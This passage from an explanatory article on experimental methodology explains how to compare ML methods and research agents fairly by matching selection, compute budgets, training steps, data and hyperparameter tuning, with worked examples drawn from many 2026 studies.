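Orcetra's median lead over the better of its competitors on these tasks was only 0.10 points, so the original comparison could not show whether Orcetra was better or had picked lucky test scores.

The corrected run logged each candidate's validation and test scores. Zhang and Zhao could then subtract the test score of the model chosen on validation data from the best test score in the same search. The difference averaged 0.27 points, about a fifth of the bound. It was zero on two-thirds of the datasets and reached 3.25 points on one. Even a small average bias can change a win rate, because many wins are by narrow margins.

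Zhang and Zhao attribute the fivefold gap mainly to testing all candidates on the same examples. An easy test set raises all the scores together, so only errors that differ between candidates can affect which one comes first. If the errors of any two candidates have correlation ρ, the bound shrinks to σ√(1 − ρ) · √(2 ln K).

Other models show this kind of similarity. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. That implies a correlation of about 0.6 between their mistakes, which would reduce the bound from 1.30 to about 0.8 points.

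Similarity at that level would explain only part of the gap. Orcetra's candidates may be more alike than the image classifiers, but Zhang and Zhao do not report how often they agreed. There are other likely reasons:

- The corrected search tried a median of 16 candidates instead of 40. The expected best of 16 independent errors is only about 1.8σ, well below the 2.72σ in the bound.
- Candidates differ in true accuracy, so a weak one needs a great deal of luck to come first.
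- The measured bias starts from a model that the validation data had already picked out as good, while the bound starts from the average candidate.

The bound is still useful as a quick check on a search that chose its model on test data. A lead smaller than the bound could be due to selection alone. A larger lead probably has another cause, but that cause could be unequal compute. If a search uses the test data only once, K is 1 and the bound is zero.

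### Enforcing the limits

Enforcing a deadline requires a separate process that can stop a run at any point. *RSIGym* (2026), an environment for testing research agents, counts every call against a budget and stops training runs in progress when the budget runs out. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, each coding agent had 18,000 seconds of processor time. A meter outside the agent's code added up the time of every Python process, including any that the agent's programs launched. Two runs exceeded the limit, by at most 17 seconds. The meter did not cover the language model's computation, which would need a separate limit.

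A run can exceed even an enforced deadline. In the corrected Orcetra run, the search took a median of 68 seconds and in one case 185, because a model already in training could use the grace period. Gijsbers and colleagues allow an extra hour for loading data, making predictions and cleaning up, but they leave it out of the time limit given to the AutoML systems so that it isn't budgeted for search. The experimenter should decide in advance how to score a run that gets killed. For a language model, one option is to score the last version saved before the deadline.

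Pinning cores means reserving particular processor cores for each job, so that other jobs on the machine can't slow it down. Memory limits can also affect results. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that, with the same model and coding tasks, removing resource limits raised the success rate by 6 percentage points compared with strict enforcement. Under strict enforcement, 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, and some of the containers running the tasks were killed over a brief spike in memory use. Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher amount at which the system kills the job. When two methods are compared, both amounts should be the same for each method.

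When the machine or the protocol changes in any way, every arm needs a new run. The regression rerun included all three systems, so it was a consistent comparison at a heavier load. Combining it with classification results from a quieter machine would have been an error. Using a frozen baseline is a worse mistake of the same kind, because only the new method runs again.

The budget each method actually used should appear in the results table, next to its score. Zhang and Zhao suggest that if median times differ by more than a few percent, the methods are being compared at different amounts of compute. A column of median times would have shown that Orcetra took twice its limit. For a language model, the table could list steps, tokens and the number of trials.

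The rest of their checklist concerns the scores:

- Report how many candidates the search evaluated, so that readers can calculate the selection bound.
- Trace the test data through the code, and make sure that no decision during the search depends on it.
- Compare the size of the lead with the noise in a single score, even if the p-value is tiny.
- When testing a change in the scoring rule, record the old and new scores in the same run, so that random differences between runs don't obscure the effect.
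- Choose a realistic threshold for ties. Zhang and Zhao counted any difference above 0.000001 as a win, although the random error in an accuracy score was thousands of times larger.

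## Matching training steps and data

If two training runs each last an hour, the faster one makes more updates and processes more data. The experimenter therefore has to choose what to hold equal, such as time, updates or data, and that choice can decide which method wins. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) recommends making the choice before picking a winner.

### Units of training budget

| Unit held equal | What it tends to favour | Claim it suits |
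|---|---|---|
| Steps | Large batches and methods that do more work in each update | More progress per update |
| Examples or tokens | Larger models and methods with slow steps | More learning from the same data |
| FLOPs (arithmetic operations) | Methods whose extra cost is not arithmetic, such as moving data in memory | Better use of computation |
| Wall-clock time | Cheap steps, efficient code and fast early learning | Best model on this machine in this time |
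| Energy | Methods that run well on low-power hardware | Less energy for the same result |

Although steps are the easiest unit to count, they are also the most easily distorted, because doubling the batch size doubles the data in each step. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error, some methods also reuse old data many times. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the number of updates, the amount of interaction with the environment, and the reuse of old data.

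Models that process the same number of tokens can process different amounts of text if they use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. In *AlphaLab* (2026), agents based on Claude Opus and GPT-5.2 each developed a small language model. The two winning models processed similar numbers of tokens, 194 million and 202 million. But a token held about 5.38 bytes of text in the Opus model and one byte in the GPT-5.2 model, so the Opus model processed about five times as much text.

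For a dense transformer, a language model that uses all its parameters for every token, the training computation is roughly

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of FLOPs, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. To process one token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Calculating how to change the parameters takes about twice as many, or 4N. The formula leaves out the optimizer's own work and the part of the computation that grows with the length of the text. In models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, N should count only the active ones.

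Wall-clock time depends on both the method and how efficiently it is implemented. *ZEMA* (2026) introduces an optimizer whose direct implementation takes 1.59 times as long per step as AdamW, while a more efficient implementation takes 1.046 times as long. In a fixed time, the direct version would complete about 63% as many steps as AdamW and the efficient one about 96%.

Energy is average power multiplied by time, so a GPU that draws 600 watts for 300 seconds uses 0.05 kilowatt-hours. If both arms run on the same GPU at similar power, matching energy is almost the same as matching time. Matching energy and matching time differ when one arm uses different hardware or leaves the GPU partly idle.

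Improving a model on one measure can make it worse on another. Chen and colleagues took a language model that an automated search had made very small and ran a second search to make it train faster. The time needed to reach a target quality fell from 570 to 450 seconds, but the model grew from 14.1 to 17.6 million parameters.

### The five-minute rule in autoresearch

*autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) is a small, widely adapted program for research agents. An agent edits one file, which contains a language model, its optimizer and its training loop. Each version trains on a single GPU for five minutes, not counting startup and compilation, which allows about 12 experiments an hour. The program then measures validation loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it has not trained on. The agent keeps a change if it lowers the loss and discards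 it otherwise. The agent is instructed not to edit a second file, which contains the data loader, the evaluation and the time limit.

Karpathy describes the runs as "directly comparable" whatever the agent changes, though not between different machines. That is true if the question is which program produces the best model in five minutes on that GPU. It is not true if the question is which architecture is better. Suppose an agent compares a narrow model with a wider, slower one:

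| | Narrow model | Wide model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 50 million | 62.5 million |
| Speed | 500,000 tokens per second | 400,000 tokens per second |
| Tokens in 300 seconds | 150 million | 120 million |
| Steps, at 524,288 tokens each | About 286 | About 229 |
| FLOPs, by the 6ND formula | 4.5 × 10¹⁶ | 4.5 × 10¹⁶ |

The two runs use equal time and FLOPs, but the narrow model sees 25% more data and makes 25% more updates. If the narrow model wins, it is the better choice for a five-minute run. To find out which architecture learns more from the same data, the experimenter would have to train the wide model for 375 seconds, so that it also sees 150 million tokens. The wide model would then use 25% more computation, so the result would not show which architecture is better at equal compute.

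Batch size can affect the loss even when training time and tokens are equal. *AutoScientists* (2026), which tested a team of agents on a task of this kind, reports that processing the same number of tokens in about twice as many steps lowered the loss by about 1%. If an agent changes the architecture and halves the batch size in the same search, a fair comparison requires rerunning the old architecture with the smaller batch.

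*AutoResearch-RL* (Jain, Yadav and Kotian, 2026) adopts the five-minute rule and adds reinforcement learning so that the agent learns from its experimental results. The paper states as a proposition that, with equal time and identical hardware, a difference in loss reflects "a genuine capability difference, not an artefact of different iteration counts". It gives no proof, and the example above is a counterexample because the two models completed different numbers of steps in equal time.

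After 101 experiments, the agent had lowered the loss from 2.847 to 2.681 bits per byte. Its final configuration differed from the baseline in several ways at once:

- The model had 14 layers instead of 12.
- The batch was up to 20% larger.
- The learning rate for one part of the optimizer rose from 0.002 to 0.0028, and weight decay fell from 0.1 to 0.04.
- The agent added a normalisation step to the attention layers and a schedule for gradient clipping.

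The extra layers and larger batch would each reduce the number of steps that fit into five minutes, by up to about 29% together if GPU efficiency stayed the same. The deeper model may therefore have scored better despite fewer updates, or the other changes may have produced the whole gain. Jain and colleagues don't report step counts or test the changes separately. Their baseline also looks weak. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, measured about 0.991 bits per byte for Karpathy's unmodified script. The setups differ, but such a large gap suggests that the baseline was undertrained or the score was calculated differently.

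*What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (Wijaya, 2026) compared an agent that could change anything in the training file with one that could change hyperparameters but not the architecture. This partly separates the effects of the two kinds of change. On English text, the unrestricted agent lowered the average loss from 1.153 to 1.123, and the restricted agent lowered it only to 1.147, so the paper attributes 81% of the gain to architecture. On text descriptions of molecules, the restricted agent did better than the unrestricted one. Each run lasted five minutes, so the 81% includes any benefit from architectures that trained faster.

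### When a longer limit changes the winner

A short time limit puts large models and large batches at a disadvantage, which shrinks as the limit grows. *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (Chavarro Polania, 2026) measured this on a version of Karpathy's program. The table shows how much each change raised the loss, in bits per byte.

| Change | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
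|---|---|---|---|
| Batch of 524,288 tokens instead of 262,144 | +0.185 | +0.082 | +0.035 |
| 8 layers instead of 6 | +0.111 | +0.057 | +0.018 |
| Wider layers | +0.111 | +0.044 | +0.006 |

The two-minute figures come from a pilot with one run per configuration, and the others from five random seeds. By ten minutes, the penalty for wider layers had almost disappeared. In a later 60-minute comparison of four configurations, a larger model did best, but it also differed from the others in ways other than size.

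Wijaya trained 20 architectures on the molecule data for five minutes and again for two hours. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.54. A five-minute test can therefore find large differences, but it often puts similar architectures in the wrong order.

Even 12 hours of training can be too short. In *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset*, Pincha, Dimnaku and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict physical simulations such as fluid flows and sound waves, giving each run 12 hours on one GPU. This allowed between 4 and 596 passes through the training data, depending on the dataset, and 7 of the 17 selected runs were still improving when time ran out.

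For one of those seven, the researchers raised the limit from 12 to 36 hours and repeated their search for good settings. The best configuration they found had a wider model, a smaller batch and a lower learning rate, and the error fell by a factor of 4.7. That reduction combines the effects of longer training and different settings, and each result comes from a single run. The comparison still shows that the 12-hour limit had influenced which configuration looked best.

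Pincha and colleagues recommend stating the limit in the claim, as in "error after at most 12 hours", along with the search procedure. They also recommend reporting the number of steps or passes and why each run stopped. A time limit allows different amounts of training on different machines, so comparisons with published scores need another precaution. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes a system that runs the baseline on its own hardware before the search starts whenever the hardware or protocol differs from the published one.

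### The learning-rate schedule trap

Most training runs lower the learning rate as they go. A high rate lets the model learn quickly at first, and a low rate lets it settle near the end, when the loss often drops noticeably. A checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through a run, is a poor substitute for a shorter run because it is saved before this drop.

With a cosine schedule, a common choice, the learning rate after a fraction t of the run is the peak rate multiplied by (1 + cos πt)/2. In the invented example from earlier, method A trained for 14,000 steps and baseline B for 10,000. Using A's checkpoint from step 10,000 would match the step counts, but A's learning rate would still be 19% of the peak, while B's had fallen to zero. The checkpoint would therefore probably score worse than a complete 10,000-step run of A. Continuing B's finished run for another 4,000 steps would also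 match the counts, but with the learning rate at zero, B's weights would not change, and it would seem that more training doesn't help B.

*ZEMA* warns that because its learning-rate schedule covered 3.2 billion tokens, the loss at 0.4 billion is not what a run planned for 0.4 billion tokens would reach. The paper considers comparisons between its two optimizers at each checkpoint fair, since both follow the same schedule. These comparisons are fair for unfinished models, but they may not predict the final ranking. Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of different optimizers can cross several times while the learning rate falls, and they recommend comparing only final checkpoints.

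The safest solution is a separate run for each length, with a schedule that ends at that length. A warmup–stable–decay schedule takes less compute. It raises the learning rate, holds it constant for most of the run and lowers it only at the end. The experimenter can save checkpoints from the constant phase and give each its own short decay, so one long run produces finished models for several training lengths. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes this approach for a family of language models. In a test of about 100,000 steps, a decay over 20,000 steps reached a lower loss than a cosine schedule. *Training for the Model You Return* (2026) started such decays at 50%, 75% and 100% of its token budget.

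The steps in the learning-rate decay count towards the budget. In a 10,000-step run with a 2,000-step decay, the decay has to start at step 8,000.

### Reading the value of extra steps from a learning curve

If the baseline has already run at several lengths, its scores can help estimate what more steps would have brought. Wen and colleagues fit AdamW's loss for each model size with the formula

L(D) = αD^(−β) + c

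where D is the amount of training data and α, β and c are fitted constants. They then find how much data AdamW would need to match another optimizer's loss. Dividing that amount by the data the other optimizer used gives its speedup.

The same method works for the invented example, with steps in place of data because the batch size is constant. Suppose complete runs of baseline B reached losses of 3.39 after 5,000 steps, 3.29 after 7,000 and 3.20 after 10,000. The curve fitted to these losses predicts 3.13 at 14,000 steps, the same loss the rerun reached. It also predicts that B would need about 14,600 steps to reach A's loss of 3.12, so A's speedup would be only about 1.04.

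However, the estimate is sensitive to small changes in the scores. If the 5,000-step run had scored 3.38 instead of 3.39, the same calculation would predict 3.12 at 14,000 steps, and A's advantage would disappear. A learning curve can show that extra steps explain most of a large gap, but a rerun is needed to settle a difference as small as 0.01.

There are several situations in which the reading fails:

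- The points are checkpoints from one run with a falling learning rate. *Evaluating Tiny Recursive Models Across Training for Code Generation* (2026) notes that such a schedule can mimic convergence, because the loss stops changing when the learning rate gets close to zero.
- The longer run would need different settings, as in the 36-hour physics experiment. A curve based on the old settings would understate what the baseline could reach.
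- The longer run would repeat data. New text usually teaches a model more than text it has already seen several times, so the curve may flatten sooner than the formula predicts.

The baseline's curve also can't show how method A would do at other training lengths. Wen and colleagues found that the optimizer Muon was the best of its type when training data was relatively scarce, but that two others, Soap and Kron, overtook it with eight times as much data.

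### Unequal data

Two arms can train on the same number of tokens but different amounts of distinct data. *ZEMA*'s 3.2 billion training tokens, for example, were about 7.7 passes through 416 million distinct tokens. A competing method trained on 3.2 billion distinct tokens would have had an advantage that the total token count would not show. The record for each arm therefore needs both the total and the distinct token counts.

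A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. Comparing hashes is a quick way to check that both arms had the same files.

| Possible difference | Check |
|---|---|
| Extra or synthetic examples | Hashes of all training files, and a separate count of synthetic examples |
| Silent subsampling | Number of distinct examples the data loader delivered, compared with the size of the dataset |
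| Additional validation labels | Number of labelled examples each arm used for training, early stopping or choosing a model |
| Pretrained weights | Hash of the starting weights, and the loss before the first update |
| Warm-up on related tasks | List of earlier training runs, and a copy of the agent's memory at the start |

A small configuration change can give a run extra training examples. At least two of the configurations that *AlphaLab* lists change the number of data shards, the files into which a dataset is split. One of them also changed the learning rate and the attention layers, so readers can't tell from its score which change helped. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (Shen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) avoided changes in the data by training on fixed shards and validating on one particular shard. If one arm receives synthetic examples, the baseline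 needs the same ones, unless the synthetic data is itself the method under test. The computing time spent generating them should also count toward the budget.

Agents often subsample, meaning they train on only part of the data, to save time. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) studied agents that ran quick pilot experiments to predict which of several programs would do best. With only 5 or 30 minutes, the agents trained on part of the data, made fewer passes over it and used fewer validation splits, partly because their prompt suggested such shortcuts. These shortcuts are reasonable in a quick test if every candidate gets the same treatment, but subsampling only for the slower method confounds the comparison.

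Validation labels become extra training data when one arm adds the validation set to its training set after choosing its settings, as Orcetra did in its corrected run. The baseline should have the same option. Extra input can matter as much as extra examples. The published models that Pincha and colleagues tried to beat received up to four previous moments of each simulation. Their own models received only one, so extra input could not explain an improvement.

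A model that starts from pretrained weights has also been trained on all the data from an earlier run. For language models, a simple way to detect this is to check the loss before the first update. A model with random weights should give roughly equal probability to every token, so its loss should be close to the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is about 9.0 for 8,192 tokens. A much lower starting loss suggests that the model has already been trained.

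Warm-up on related tasks can help the agent as well as the model it trains. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol with and without its experience from earlier tasks. As the time limit per task rose from 15 to 60 minutes, the average advantage of experience grew for the first solution and shrank for the final one. The study repeated each comparison only three times. An experimenter can keep experience from favoring one arm by clearing the agent's memory before each arm or by giving it the same notes in both.

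The order of the examples can matter even when the files and counts match. Wen and colleagues found that the code behind an earlier test of the optimizer Sophia did not fully shuffle its data. AdamW's best learning rate was much lower there than with fully shuffled data. In their own tests, Sophia gave no significant speedup for models under 500 million parameters. Logging each batch's example IDs would show whether two arms received the examples in the same order.

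In a long project, the data can also change between phases. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that worked for several weeks in three phases and lists differences in data augmentation, number of passes and dataset difficulty among its limitations. Because of such differences, a baseline score from one phase can't serve as the reference in another.

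If the new method is a way of selecting data, the training sets have to differ, but everything else should stay the same. AI Engineer's *Autoresearch and Automated Experimentation* gives the example of DataComp-LM, a 2024 study of ways to filter web text. The researchers trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on 28.8 billion tokens each, with the same training settings. One filter raised the average score on 22 tasks from 27.5 to 30.2. A filter may also change the mix of topics, and that change is part of its effect. Testing whether the filter helps beyond changing the mix would require another comparison, in which both datasets have the same proportions of each topic.

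## Matching hyperparameter tuning

Two arms can train for equal numbers of steps on the same data and still differ in how many configurations the agent tried. Extra trials raise the best score even when the method adds nothing. Suppose every trial of a method scores somewhere between 70 and 80, with all values equally likely. The best of n independent trials is below x only if all n trials are, which has probability ((x − 70)/10)^n. Averaging over this distribution gives

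expected best of n = 70 + 10n/(n + 1)

or 78.0 for 4 trials and 79.8 for 49. An agent that gives its own method 49 trials and the baseline 4 will report an average gain of 1.8 points, even if the two methods are the same program under different names.

The first few trials matter most. The nth independent trial beats all earlier ones with probability 1/n, since each of the n trials is equally likely to be the highest. *Random Search Hyper-Parameter Tuning* (2022) lists this falling chance of improvement among the reasons tuning is hard to plan. In the example, going from 1 trial to 4 adds 3 points, but going from 49 to 52 adds only 0.01. Three extra trials therefore help a baseline that ran once much more than they help a well-tuned method.

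### Curves of expected best score

Giving both methods the same number of trials removes this advantage, but the number can still decide which one wins. Suppose method C's trials score between 70 and 80, and method D's between 60 and 82:

| Trials for each method | Expected best, C | Expected best, D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0 | 71.0 |
| 4 | 78.0 | 77.6 |
| 5 | 78.3 | 78.3 |
| 49 | 79.8 | 81.6 |

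D scores worse than C in a typical trial but better at its best settings, so C leads with fewer than five trials and D leads with more. Plotting the expected best score against the number of trials shows this change, which a single pair of scores cannot show.

An experimenter can draw the curve from trials that are already in the log. Suppose a random search ran M trials, with scores x₁ to x_M sorted from lowest to highest. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, recommend estimating the expected best of n as

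V(n) = Σ xᵢ · [(i/M)^n − ((i − 1)/M)^n], summed over i from 1 to M

The expression in square brackets is the probability that xᵢ is the highest of n scores drawn from the log, if the same score can come up more than once. The same researchers had introduced this estimate in *Show Your Work* (2019). An alternative never draws the same trial twice:

U(n) = Σ xᵢ · choose(i − 1, n − 1) / choose(M, n)

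where choose(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items from a. For example, suppose four trials scored 71, 74, 75 and 79. For n = 2, V is 76.3. U is 76.8, the average of the higher score over all six possible pairs.

U is correct on average, and V tends to be slightly low. However, U varies more from one log to another, and in simulations with logs of 30 trials V had the smaller average squared error. Dodge and colleagues also used 100 trials of each of two text classifiers to establish which was better, then drew samples of 15 to 30 trials. In these samples, U was higher for the worse classifier more often than V was. They had set n equal to the sample size, which makes U the highest score in the sample, so this result is evidence against the common practice of comparing only the best run of each method.

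The estimates have three limits:

- They can't predict results beyond M trials. As n approaches M, the curve flattens towards the best score in the log, whether or not more trials would help. If one arm had 49 trials and the other had 4, the fair comparison is at 4.
- They assume independent trials. An agent chooses each configuration in light of earlier results, so its late trials are usually better than its early ones. The alternative is to repeat the agent's whole search with several seeds and average the best score so far at each trial.
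- They describe validation scores, which selection inflates, so the chosen configuration still needs a separate test.

Even so, V can serve as a rough check on the invented comparison of methods A and B. A's loss of 3.12 was the best of nine completed runs, while B reached 3.13 in its only run of 14,000 steps. If A's nine runs averaged 3.14, both estimates for n = 1 would equal that average. A single run of A would then typically reach 3.14, which is slightly worse than B's result.

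### How much tuning alone can achieve

Ferreira and colleagues measured the effect of tuning on the autoresearch task, in which every training run lasts five minutes. They compared nine ways of choosing the settings. Four were classical algorithms that use no language model:

- Random search.
- TPE, which estimates where good settings are concentrated.
- SMAC, which predicts scores from earlier trials with a set of decision trees.
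- CMA-ES, which gradually moves a cloud of candidate settings towards the better ones.

Another four methods used the language model Qwen3.5-27B. Two were versions of LLAMBO, in which the model predicts how configurations will score. The other two were agents, one that picked settings and one that rewrote the training code. The ninth method, Centaur, runs CMA-ES but lets a language model override its proposals in about 30% of trials.

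Each method had 24 hours of training time per seed, with three seeds, and started from Karpathy's default configuration, which has a loss of about 0.991 bits per byte. Every method except the code-editing agent searched the same 14 hyperparameters over the same ranges.

| Method | Average trials per seed | Trials that ran out of memory | Best loss (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 334 | 15% | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 |
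| TPE | 317 | 11% | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 |
| SMAC | 431 | 36% | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 |
| CMA-ES | 336 | 16% | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 |
| Code-editing agent | 324 | 12% | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 |
| LLAMBO, original version | 496 | 48% | 0.9862 ± 0.0041 |
| Random search | 568 | 56% | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 |
| LLAMBO, Optuna version | 629 | 61% | 0.9882 ± 0.0012 |
| Settings-only agent | 289 | 1% | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 |

TPE lowered the loss by about 0.014 by tuning alone. If an agent adds a new component to the default script and reports a smaller improvement than that, tuning the original script might have achieved as much. Tuning here covers more than learning rates, because the 14 hyperparameters include model depth and batch size.

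The 24 hours did not include the time the language models took to produce their proposals. Ferreira and colleagues left it out to separate the quality of the search from the time spent running the model, which is reasonable for comparing how well the methods pick settings. Including it would have widened the classical methods' lead over the agents and could have reversed Centaur's lead of only 0.0005 over TPE.

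Replacing Qwen with Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve the results. The code-editing agent reached 0.9826 and Centaur 0.9767. Claude Opus 4.6 did better, at 0.9770 for the agent and 0.9739 for Centaur. In May 2026, Ferreira and colleagues updated the results with five to eight seeds per method. TPE's mean loss fell from 0.9768 in the paper to 0.9755 with eight seeds, although the update gives the earlier mean as about 0.9760. The code-editing agent with Opus 4.6 fell from 0.9770 to 0.9753, moving from just behind TPE to just ahead. Neither method had changed, and the new difference between them is well within the noise (p = 0.41).

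Centaur with Opus 4.6 still beat TPE, with a score of 0.9738, but the p-value was 0.055. This was also the best of nine combinations of method and Claude model, and with Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 Centaur did worse than TPE. The evidence for the hybrid is therefore suggestive at best. Three seeds were too few to rank methods this close together, so both the baseline and the new method needed more.

### Inherited tuning

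A default configuration can reflect a great deal of earlier tuning that no log records. Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues (2026), in *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?*, traced an apparent advantage of language models to this source. They tested an advisor in which Claude Haiku proposes a model and its settings for a tabular dataset, receives the score and proposes again. They compared methods on eight datasets with five seeds each, and every method searched the same space. The table shows average cross-validation accuracy. GP-BO is a classical method that fits a smooth statistical model to earlier scores.

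| Method | 1 evaluation | 5 | 12 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model advisor | 88.7% | 89.0% | 89.1% | – |
| Random search | 83.7% | 88.2% | 89.2% | 90.0% |
| TPE | 86.7% | 88.7% | 89.5% | 90.1% |
| GP-BO | 86.3% | 88.3% | 89.3% | 89.9% |

The advisor's lead of 2 to 5 points after one evaluation came from a fixed default, a random forest with 100 trees, which the program evaluated before it called the language model, so the lead is not evidence of the model's prior knowledge. The starting score was the same to within 0.01 points for all seven language models tested. Over the full 12 evaluations, Haiku's own proposals raised the cross-validation score by 0.40 points but did not improve the score on held-out test data (−0.01 points).

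Rodrigues and colleagues then gave random search the same default as its first trial. The advisor led by 0.20 points after two evaluations, no longer led after five, and was 0.37 points behind after twelve. This control is exact for random search, whose later draws don't depend on the first trial, but only approximate for TPE and GP-BO, because a good first trial would also change what they try next.

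A default can also limit a search. On a dataset called *vehicle*, the advisor kept proposing configurations close to the default and reached a test accuracy of 73.3%, while random search reached 82.4%. Two of the other language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.7-max, moved away from the default and reached 82.0%. One dataset is too little evidence to tell which models have this problem.

Inherited settings can be bad for a baseline too. Many optimizer papers took their AdamW baseline's learning rate of 0.0006 from the familiar GPT-3 recipe, which wasn't right for the small models in those papers. In one sweep by Wen and colleagues, AdamW's best learning rate was 0.008, about 13 times higher.

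A baseline may also benefit from the work of the agent it is compared with. Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, analysed 10,469 experiments in which two agents built detectors for collisions in dashcam video. Drawing at random from the configurations that the agents had already produced gave an average precision (a detection score with a maximum of 1) of 0.988 after 50 draws, compared with 0.985 for the agents' own search at that point. The agents had already filled the pool with good configurations, so this result does not show that random search is better. Random configurations from the full search space reached only 0.965.

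Language models may benefit from earlier tuning recorded in their training data. Ferreira and colleagues removed the full logs of their language-model calls from public view because a future model trained on them could score well on the benchmark by recalling good settings.

Nobody can count the trials that went into an old default, but two comparisons can show whether those trials affect the result. In the first, the new method and the baseline each start from their own default and get the same number of further trials. In the second, both start from random configurations. If the new method wins only in the second, the baseline's inherited settings helped more than the new idea did. If it wins only in the first, its own default may be the reason.

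### Methods that change the effective learning rate

A method can change a hyperparameter's effect without changing its nominal value. Reinforcement learning for agents offers a possible example. In one common procedure, a language model attempts each task eight times, and training favours the attempts that scored above the group's average. If all eight attempts get the same reward, they add nothing to the gradient, the signal that directs each update. The program still counts them when it averages over the whole batch, which makes the gradient smaller.

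*Selective Rollout* (Zhai and Wang, 2026) saves time by stopping such groups early. After ten steps, the program checks whether the eight attempts have taken nearly the same actions and, if so, drops the group from the batch. Training finished 10.7% sooner on average over four seeds. The success rate on 50 unseen tasks was 44.0% with the method and 41.5% without it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

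Both arms used a nominal learning rate of 0.00005, but dropping groups cut the share of uninformative attempts in each batch from about 40% to 28%. The informative share therefore rose from 60% to 72%, which should make the average gradient 0.72/0.60 = 1.20 times as large. The measured factor was 1.16. Zhai and Wang believe that the larger updates explain the higher success rate, and suggest that multiplying the baseline's learning rate by about 1.16 could roughly reproduce it. They call this approximation crude because the share of uninformative attempts varied between 25% and 70% during training. They did not report a baseline run with the higher learning rate.

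The explanation may be wrong because the researchers trained with AdamW, which divides a running average of the gradients by a running estimate of their size. If every gradient becomes 16% larger, both quantities grow by 16% and the update stays almost the same. Only changes in gradient size between steps would affect the updates. The time saving doesn't depend on whether the explanation is right, but the researchers could settle the question by running the baseline at several learning rates, including one 1.16 times higher, and logging the size of each parameter update.

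Other methods rescale updates by design. *Navigating LLM Valley* describes LAMB, an optimizer that multiplies each layer's learning rate by a ratio it calculates during training. Two optimizers with the same nominal rate can therefore make updates of very different sizes. If each arm gets its own learning-rate sweep, a method that only rescales updates will have little or no advantage left.

### How far retuning shrinks claimed gains

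Wen and colleagues gave each optimizer its own hyperparameter sweep and found that some published speedups shrank. The developers of Muon and MARS had claimed to train language models twice as fast as AdamW. After retuning, Muon was about 1.3 times as fast for small models and less for larger ones. The group of optimizers that includes MARS had an average speedup below 1.2. Soap's developers had claimed a speedup of only 1.4, which was among the claims closest to the retuned results. They were also among the few who had tuned the AdamW baseline separately.

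Wen and colleagues tuned each optimizer by coordinate descent. They started near the settings in the optimizer's original paper, tried a list of values for one hyperparameter while holding the others fixed, and kept a new value only if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They repeated this for every hyperparameter until no change helped. This procedure can miss settings that work well only in combination, but it is the same for every optimizer.

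In one of these sweeps, a longer warmup and a smaller batch lowered AdamW's loss from 3.298 to 3.263. This 0.035 improvement is more than three times the 0.01 left to method A in the invented example. Rankings were also sensitive to hyperparameters. In one experiment, doubling Soap's best learning rate erased its lead over MARS.

Careful tuning does not settle every ranking, because a tuned comparison holds for the conditions in which the tuning took place. A concurrent benchmark by Semenov and colleagues placed MARS above Muon, the reverse of what Wen and colleagues found. Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement mostly to batch size, because Semenov's group did its most thorough tuning with much smaller batches. They also point to that group's narrower learning-rate search on larger models.

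Architecture sometimes accounts for more of the difference in scores than tuning does. In the dashcam experiments, Li calculated that architecture explained 94% of the variance in scores, and hyperparameters within an architecture explained 6%. On a second collision dataset, architecture explained 75%. But these percentages cover all the configurations the agents tried, including very weak architectures, so they don't show how much of one strong architecture's narrow lead over another comes from tuning. The system also ran extra hyperparameter sweeps for configurations that looked promising, so the better architectures probably received more tuning.

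### Equal trials or equal compute

If one method takes twice as long to train as another, it gets half as many tuning trials for the same compute. This matters more when the budget is small. If scores are uniformly distributed between 70 and 80, running 12 trials instead of 24 lowers the expected best score from 79.6 to 79.2, while running 2 instead of 4 lowers it from 78.0 to 76.7.

*Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) tested whether its results depended on matching optimizers by number of trials or by computing time. The researchers first gave each optimizer 100 trials, then simulated 1,000 searches in which the optimizers had equal computing time, and the conclusions stayed the same. The optimizers all needed about the same computing time per update, so the result may not carry over to methods with very different running times.

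Methods given equal compute can also run very different numbers of trials. In the study by Ferreira and colleagues, the number of trials per seed ranged from 289 to 629 because configurations that ran out of memory failed within 30 seconds. Excluding failures, every method completed roughly 245 to 290 trials.

Giving both methods the same number of trials, each of the same length, is usually better for testing a claim about the idea itself, because both then get the same search effort. Equal compute makes more sense when the claim is about what a team can achieve on its own hardware. Trials are harder to count for search algorithms that test many configurations on part of the data. Rodrigues and colleagues left one such algorithm off their curves because counting its partial evaluations as full ones would have been unfair. They reported its total resource use instead.

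### Unequal search spaces

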